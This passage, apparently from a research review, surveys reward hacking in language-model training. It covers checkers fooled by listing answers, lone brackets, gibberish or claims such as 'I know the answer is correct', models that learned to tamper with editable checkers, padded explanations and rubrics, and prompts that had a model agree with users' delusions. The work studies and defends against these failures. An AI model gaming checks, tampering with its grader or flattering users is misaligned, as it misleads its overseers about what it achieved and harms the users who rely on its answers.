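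False negatives of this kind are the usual problem with mathematics checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit that rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the rewritten answers. The audit also found false positives in one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

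### Correct checks of the wrong thing

A checker without bugs can still reward the wrong behaviour if it tests only part of what the developers want. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and lists which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a general rule that explains the difference. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

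The usual checker applies the model's rule to the listed trains and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. But the answer "train 0 goes east" also gets every direction right, and it contains no rule. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues added a second check that renames the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other features unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while an answer that names train 0 fails.

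The table shows how often models gave answers that passed the first check and failed the second. Each difficulty level had 250 puzzles.

| Model | Listing answers, medium puzzles | Listing answers, hard puzzles | Hard puzzles solved with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
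| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

None of the models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, listed trains. This suggests that RLVR causes the listing, but the comparison is weak evidence on its own. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models, which did go through RLVR, never listed trains either. The third, OLMo 3.1, had the same kind of training as OLMo 3 but more of it, and gave 13 answers that listed trains in 1,000 puzzles.

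A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming check. For the copy trained with the usual checker, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the usual checker then kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap.

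The better checker was also a fixed, hand-written program. It worked because listing the trains no longer earned the reward, so finding a rule became the easier way to earn it. But a model could still pass the renaming check without finding a general rule, by describing each eastbound train in full instead of naming it. The researchers measured the gap with that same check, so their results would not reveal this trick. Testing the answer on new trains would catch it.

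Rewards for mathematical proofs have a similar weakness, even though proof checkers are among the most reliable programs. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it cannot confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a translator mistakenly turns a hard conjecture into a trivial formal statement, a model can earn its reward by proving that statement.

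Tests try a program on only a few inputs, but the program has to work on all of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, using a public collection of short programming tasks called MBPP. Its original tests try about three inputs per task, and a later project added about a hundred more. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the tasks, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the method and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

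The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on tasks the model had not trained on, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The weak tests overstated the model's ability but did little measurable harm to what it learned.

Zhang also inspected all 2,821 recorded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were definitely wrong. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Adding tests therefore helps, but the added tests can also be wrong.

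The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes, and training with the weak tests didn't correct them. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no rise in this share, although for one of them the data can't rule out a moderate rise.

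These mistakes were predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and noted which tasks had tests that accepted wrong ones. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the tasks that had looked sound. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the problem.

### A checker that the model can change

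A model with permission to edit the checker or the files the checker relies on can earn the reward by changing those instead of doing the task.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a number puzzle with this weakness and recorded both the reward and whether the model had really solved the puzzle. Of eight models they trained with RLVR alone, two learned to tamper, and the other six mostly got better at the puzzle.

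The researchers then trained those six models on about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model before resuming RLVR. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. After RLVR resumed, two of the six models came to tamper in 80% to 90% of their attempts, while one of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, almost never did. The weak check had let bad examples into the training data, and it then rewarded the models for copying them.

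### Why studies disagree about false positives

Some experiments suggest that a checker's errors have little effect on training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MBPP with deliberately corrupted rewards. With 20% noise, its final score was within about one percentage point of the score without noise, and with 30% it was within about two.

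There is a simple reason why training can tolerate random errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *p* and rejects a right one with probability *q*. A right answer then earns 1 − *q* on average and a wrong one earns *p*, so the advantage of being right is

*J* = 1 − *p* − *q*.

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, *J* is 0.7, and the model has 70% of the usual incentive to be right. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mostly slow training when *J* is positive, but when *J* is zero or negative, more training cannot help and may do harm. At the same *J*, false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on coding tasks with *J* at 0.3, in which the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Without errors, the score was 20.8.

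This calculation assumes that errors are random, but a checker with a bug accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases on sums with several decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final score. The researchers then made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model answered 85.6% of the sums correctly after training with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

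The two words had different effects because they accompanied different habits in the model's responses. A response can begin with "Certainly!" and continue with correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response began that way, they all earned the same reward, and learning stopped. Responses with the word "python" tended to contain code, which the model could not run, followed by an invented result. Rewarding the word therefore reinforced this habit, which led to wrong answers.

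A checker's error rate before training predicts such outcomes poorly. In another of these experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer errors before training, but the model ended up worse. One-sided errors steadily push the model's answers in that direction, with no errors on the other side to roughly cancel them out.

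Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation that could reconcile many of these results. Suppose the checker accepts a certain wrong answer on a share *u* of all questions, and the model currently earns the reward on a share *V* of its attempts. Where the checker accepts the wrong answer, it earns 1 against an average of *V*, so training pushes it up by 1 − *V*. Where the checker rejects it, training pushes it down by *V*. (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) If the model gives that answer equally often on every question, and each push carries over equally to all the others, the total push is

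*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*.

A trick that works on 30% of questions becomes more common while the model earns the reward 20% of the time, and less common once the model earns it 60% of the time. A trick that works on every question keeps spreading until every attempt earns the reward.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model and 64 multiplication questions. The checker always accepted exactly one wrong answer per question, so its error rate never changed, but the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When every question had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, and the model reached 97% accuracy. When all 64 questions shared the same wrong answer, 16% of the accepted answers were wrong on average after training, and accuracy was 84%.

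The ten runs behind the second average ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, and the share of wrong answers fell in only half of them. Faster training made the shared wrong answer spread in all ten. The formula is too simple to predict exactly when a wrong answer will start to spread, but shared errors did more harm than scattered ones at nearly every training speed the researchers tried.

This explanation also fits the larger experiments. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, and adding "python" worked on every sum. But a wrong program that passes the three weak tests on one MBPP task usually doesn't work on the next, so the model had no general trick to learn. On the task that rewarded wrong programs most persistently, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and Zhang's models were much smaller than the ones companies use, so larger models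 might find tricks that these missed.

Developers should first fix the errors that a model can repeat on many questions. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points.

### Why secrecy protects so little

Unlike most people who game a rule, a model in training has no idea how the rule works and does not decide to exploit it. It also makes far more attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all, so a trick that turns up by chance in one answer out of 100,000 would appear about 53 times. Each time the trick works on a question that the model otherwise fails, training reinforces it as strongly as possible, and it soon becomes more common.

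A model can also exploit a reward without intending to. In the "python" experiment, some of the model's early responses happened to contain the word, the checker accepted them, and training made similar responses more likely, without the model having to notice that the word earned a reward.

A model in training can also exploit a rule without ever reading it. Egashira and colleagues ran one experiment in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, and the models received no explanation. A Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ended up answering in Chinese. An OLMo model repeated English words in a way that misled the language-detection software. Ray's search, which likewise received only rewards, found a bug in the arithmetic checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray made this easy by supplying a fixed list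 of possible answers, but a training run has millions of tries.

Secrecy therefore cannot deter a model by making the rule hard to learn, as it deterred some people in the previous section. A flaw in the checker may still go unexploited, because the model may never stumble on it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, phrases that were rare at the start and went with wrong answers became even rarer, although the checker accepted them. A bug that accepts any response containing one particular string of 40 random letters would probably go unexploited for a whole training run. Keeping such a string secret is sensible, since a model might reproduce it if it appeared in the training text. But most bugs accept ordinary behaviour, such as stating several numbers or opening with a polite word, which models produce without any hint.

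Developers can make better use of secrecy by keeping a second check out of the reward altogether, because training cannot adapt the model to results it never uses. Zhang's tests on unseen tasks served as such a check, and showed that the extra 8.37 points of reward reflected almost no extra skill. Once developers add the second check to the reward, the model starts to adapt to that one too, but the check can still help if it is accurate. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one at every tenth step, models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed the accurate checker at every second step, and in most cases the models still produced the rewarded words alongside correct answers.

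## Hand-written and learned rewards under the same pressure

The verifiers in the previous section compared an answer with a known solution or ran tests. No short program can check whether a summary is clear or advice is helpful, so developers train a reward model on human judgments for such tasks. They usually freeze the reward model before training another model against it, so it can be as fixed as a hand-written checker.

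People first compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

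Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. They then train the main model to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

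### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, that answer's score will be about 3.5 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above average. The other half of the gain is error, because an answer is more likely to be picked if its error raises its score. With 10,000 answers, the score is 5.4 above average and the quality 2.7.

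In this simple case, harder selection wastes effort but still improves quality. Real reward models can do worse because their errors are uneven. A reward model learns from ordinary answers and is most accurate on those. Training pushes the main model towards whatever scores highest, which may be a kind of answer missing from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Its errors can be much larger on such answers.

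In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

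The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from what it originally wrote. When the researchers picked the best of *n* answers, the gain in gold score followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

*d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

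The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and loses the whole gain at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly and loses the whole gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with selections from up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

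Later work has mostly extended this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's choices, so the problem occurs even without a separate reward model.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

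√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. If the improvement is proportional to √(ln *M*), increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let a model move further from its original behaviour only as they collect more comparisons. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as well, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round brings a smaller gain.

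### One model trained against both kinds of checker

These studies tested only learned rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared learned and hand-written checkers on mathematics problems, where both can be used.

The first test ran three popular hand-written checkers on answers from a strong open model. GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators on a sample, decided which answers were correct. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. A checker might reject "180 minutes" when the listed solution is "3 hours". The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, one checker recognised only 47% of correct answers.

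Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which a language model rechecked the answers that the hand-written checker rejected. They used this hybrid to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on six sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model scored 41.0 on average. The table also shows how well each language model did, in a fixed test before training, at judging answers that a hand-written checker had rejected.

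| Checker used for the reward | Share of its acceptances that were correct | Share of correct answers it accepted | Best average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Hand-written, then an off-the-shelf model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Hand-written, then the same model fine-tuned to check answers | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The off-the-shelf model raised the final score by 2.3 points and made training take about 26% longer. More training did not close the gap, so the hand-written checker's errors did lasting harm to the score.

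The fine-tuned checker was more accurate in the fixed test but led to a worse result. After about 450 training steps, the reward suddenly rose, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long stretch of meaningless text, and the checker accepted both as correct solutions. The performance of the model being trained later collapsed, and the 55.6 in the table is its best score before the collapse. On a second dataset, using the fine-tuned checker lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

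### Why a fixed test did not predict this

A fixed test contains answers from models that have never trained against the checker. Suppose a checker accepts every lone bracket, and one ordinary answer in 100,000 is a lone bracket. This flaw adds 0.001 percentage points to the checker's error rate, too little for an ordinary test to detect. But once training has made the trick common, as the previous section described, nearly every reward can be a mistake.

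Huang and colleagues therefore tested many checkers on wrong answers designed to fool them. The table shows how often three kinds of trick worked. In the first, the answer opens with a claim such as "I know the answer is correct".

| Checker | Output | Opening claim | Lone symbol | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model from the hybrid | Reasoning, then verdict | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
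| The same model, fine-tuned | Reasoning, then verdict | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned | Reasoning, then verdict | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, off the shelf | Reasoning, then verdict | 4.5% | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, off the shelf | Reasoning, then verdict | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned | Verdict only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In the fixed test, General-Verifier and xVerify-3B were each correct on 90% of the answers they accepted, and General-Verifier recognised more of the correct answers. But the opening claim fooled General-Verifier about a hundred times as often as it fooled xVerify-3B. Even a large mathematics model, with 72 billion parameters, accepted nearly a fifth of the lone symbols.

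xVerify is a discriminative checker, meaning that it gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick more text to influence on the way to the verdict. They also suggest that training a checker only to separate right from wrong answers teaches it to ignore irrelevant features. When they trained a model against xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the model did at least as well on a hard competition as with any other checker they had tried on the same data. That is only one training run, but it shows that a learned checker can withstand this kind of pressure.

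Tests with known tricks also don't reliably show which flaws a model will exploit in training. Fine-tuning the checker halved the success rate of gibberish in the table, yet gibberish was one of the two main exploits in training, probably because the model could search during training for the kinds that still worked. The off-the-shelf checker accepted more than a fifth of the lone symbols, but the model trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model was too weak to find the flaw. Developers therefore can't rely on a checker's good record with a weaker model when they reuse it with a stronger one.

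### Rules that give the benefit of the doubt

The reference in these experiments, GPT-4o, is itself a learned judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The task involves access policies, which are lists of rules that decide whether to allow or block an action by a piece of software. Each decision depends on ten facts, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and a computer can check all 124,416 possible combinations.

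The model had to explain a decision by citing the facts behind it. A set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and the best explanation cites a sufficient set with nothing to spare. Suppose that three facts are the only such set, and the model cites those three and five others. Its recall is 1, because it cited everything needed, but its precision is only 3/8. The true reward combines the two as

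2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited facts are sufficient gives full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact reward and against flawed versions of it. Every copy started with a true reward of 0.731.

| Reward used in training | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
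| Checks only that the cited facts are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |
| Checks only recall | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads each fact's citation 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact, but misreads each fact's citation 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs |
| A language model identifies the cited facts | 0.865 |

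The sufficiency check was a short, hand-written program without a bug, but during training the model learned to defeat it by citing more and more facts. In one of the two runs, the check gave a score of 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The recall check, another simple rule, failed in the same way. Both rules are optimistic: they tend to score explanations above their true value, and they accept extra facts by default.

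The learned judge did no measurable harm. Its scores were slightly too low on average, and when two explanations differed in quality, it ranked the worse one higher only 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency check in a similar test. One run with one judge is weak evidence that learned judges are safe, but it shows that a learned judge can be a better reward than a hand-written rule, even on a task with an exact answer.

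For the same amount of ranking error, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second set of experiments with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, but this estimate is so imprecise that it reliably shows only that optimistic verifiers did more damage. In the original runs, the sufficiency check lowered true reward by 0.218 compared with the exact reward. In ten later runs it lowered it by between 0.017 and 0.096, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

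### Rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones

A strict rule that compares answers with a known solution mostly errs by rejecting good answers, while a learned judge accepts more bad ones. This difference matters more in training than in an ordinary test, because training changes how often each mistake occurs. If a rule rejects "180 minutes" but accepts "3 hours", the model learns to write "3 hours" and the mistake becomes rarer. If a judge accepts a bracket as an answer, the model learns to write brackets and the mistake becomes more common.

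Strictness still has drawbacks. When a rule rejects every correct answer that the model can produce to a question, the model learns nothing from that question. The model may also adapt in unwanted ways, as the Qwen model in the previous section did when it switched to Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. Random rejections also do harm. In the access-policy experiment, misreading 30% of citations made the verifier pessimistic on average, yet the model did about as badly as with the sufficiency check. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

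As in the previous section, the most worrying errors are those a model can repeat. A judge's scattered mistakes may be worth tolerating if the judge also recovers good answers. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid, about 30% of the answers the off-the-shelf model rescued on problems from their training dataset were wrong, but it still improved the result. The fine-tuned version had almost the same share of wrong rescues, 31%, but some of its mistakes followed a pattern that a model could find during training.

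Huang and colleagues recommend using a hand-written checker alone when it recognises nearly all correct answers. Otherwise, they recommend combining it with a learned checker, preferably a discriminative model. The model being trained can exploit errors in either checker, so the learned one needs to be hard to trick as well as accurate on ordinary answers.

### Open-ended work and rubrics

All of this assumes that a strict rule is available, but most tasks have none, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Helpfulness and the quality of a summary, for example, are hard to write as a reward. A developer could count words or check for required headings, but a model could then pass those checks with a useless summary.

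Rubrics are a common compromise between hand-written and learned rewards. People, or sometimes a language model, write a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the reader to call an ambulance. The list is as readable as any hand-written rule, but the judge is learned, so a model trained on the rubric can exploit the judge's errors as well as gaps in the list.

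*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two weaknesses by using a panel of stronger judges to check models trained on medical and scientific questions. Training with weak judges produced gains in reward that the panel did not confirm. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge scored medical answers, it was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training, and 65% later. A strong judge showed no such trend.

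Better judges did not fix the rubric's flaws, however. When judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of requests. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a longer answer can meet more of them, and no criterion penalises an added falsehood. The sufficiency check had the same weakness and gave full marks to an explanation padded with irrelevant facts.

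Breaking a judgment into criteria can still help. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that followed a checklist and trained better models than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on a standard test. They also report that rubrics with missing criteria reduced performance gradually, while rubrics with reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

Training may exploit only some of a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to see how training exploits them. In experiments of this kind that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training exploited six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases towards features less related to the task took longer to exploit. An auditing program with no information about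 the judge detected all six cases, so developers may be able to catch this kind of gaming without knowing the flaw in advance.

Judges can also serve as rewards without a rubric. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using smaller and larger judges to choose the better of two. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit readers' votes, served as the reference. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the reference more often in a fixed test, but judges that chose without reasoning produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons.

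More training could also make a judge worse as a reward. One reasoning judge produced better writers when it agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time than after further training raised its agreement to 82.3%. This fits what Huang and colleagues found with mathematics checkers, where the checker that gave only a verdict was the hardest to fool. In both studies, however, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

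The stories also give reason for caution about the reference model's ratings. In one of the highly rated cases, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A human reader would notice this after a few stories, but a judge that sees only two at a time cannot penalise it. A second, independent judge preferred the stories trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. The ranking of the two kinds of judge may therefore partly reflect the reference model's preferences.

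Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem in another experiment with reasoning judges, where the trained model's answers also fooled the stronger reference judge. The model reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. A high score from a second learned judge therefore does not prove that the first one was sound.

### Whether readability helps repair

A readable rule is easier to repair once somebody knows how a model exploits it. The sufficiency check fails because it ignores extra facts, and the obvious repair is to add precision to the formula, as Arunkumar and colleagues recommend. Helff and colleagues repaired their train-puzzle checker by renaming the trains. Both repairs are short, and a programmer can see what they change.

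A readable reward can also help developers find a flaw before training. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted that the sufficiency check would lead to padding before they ran the experiment. They also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, which requires no training run. But this test relied on knowing the true reward, and developers rarely know it outside such artificial tasks.

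A fine-tuned checker is harder to repair. A programmer can add a rule that rejects a lone bracket, but no short description covers all the meaningless text the checker might accept. Retraining the checker on examples of gibberish might fix the known cases but leave others or create new ones. Rubrics fall between hand-written rules and fine-tuned checkers. Anyone can add a criterion that penalises false statements, but the repair works only if the judge can recognise them.

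Researchers have also tried to describe a reward's weak points in readable terms. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a flawed reward that has a correlation of *r* with the true one on ordinary behaviour. Many possible true rewards fit that description. Their method trains a model to do well even under the worst of them, which in effect penalises unfamiliar behaviour. The weight of this penalty relative to the flawed reward is

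√(1 − *r*²)/*r*.

The weight is about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 3.2 at 0.3, so the model stays closer to familiar behaviour when the reward is less reliable.

In one version of the method, every possible reward is a weighted sum of known features. For traffic control, these might be the cars' speed, their acceleration and the gaps between them. A developer can use the worst-case weights to see which features a model could exploit and to revise the reward.

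This works less well if the list of features is wrong. In the traffic experiment, the flawed reward used average speed, while the true one used commuting time. The version with readable weights did best when the researchers tested it on the features it had trained with. Its performance fell when they used the true features, while the version without readable weights barely changed. Developers can use a readable list to see which of its features to worry about, but not to discover that they left one out.

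Another approach makes the model's strategy readable, rather than making the reward readable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and had a second language model improve its written instructions. The second model reviewed some answers and their rewards, then proposed new instructions, which the method kept if they raised the reward. Whatever the process learned was therefore in the instructions, in plain text.

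The researchers tried this on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated user asked whether a delusional belief was true. The reward favoured agreement if the user trusted AI and a sensible answer if the user was sceptical. Instructions that led to frequent gaming usually described the trick openly, such as by telling the model to agree with trusting users. When they trained the weights by reinforcement learning instead, the model mentioned its tricks less consistently in its written reasoning.

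The researchers then had a language model delete the lines that described gaming. The flawed reward fell, but the true reward rose and the model gamed less. Deleting lines is much simpler than retraining a model, and it works even when nobody can change the reward, such as when the reward comes from users' approval.

This method also has limits. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so the method may miss tricks that ordinary training would find. In most of the experiments, the researchers also told the second model to look for ways to game the reward, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them. The model that deleted the lines knew which trick to remove, but a developer facing an unknown flaw would first have to recognise it in the text. In rare cases, the instructions led to gaming indirectly, without describing the trick.
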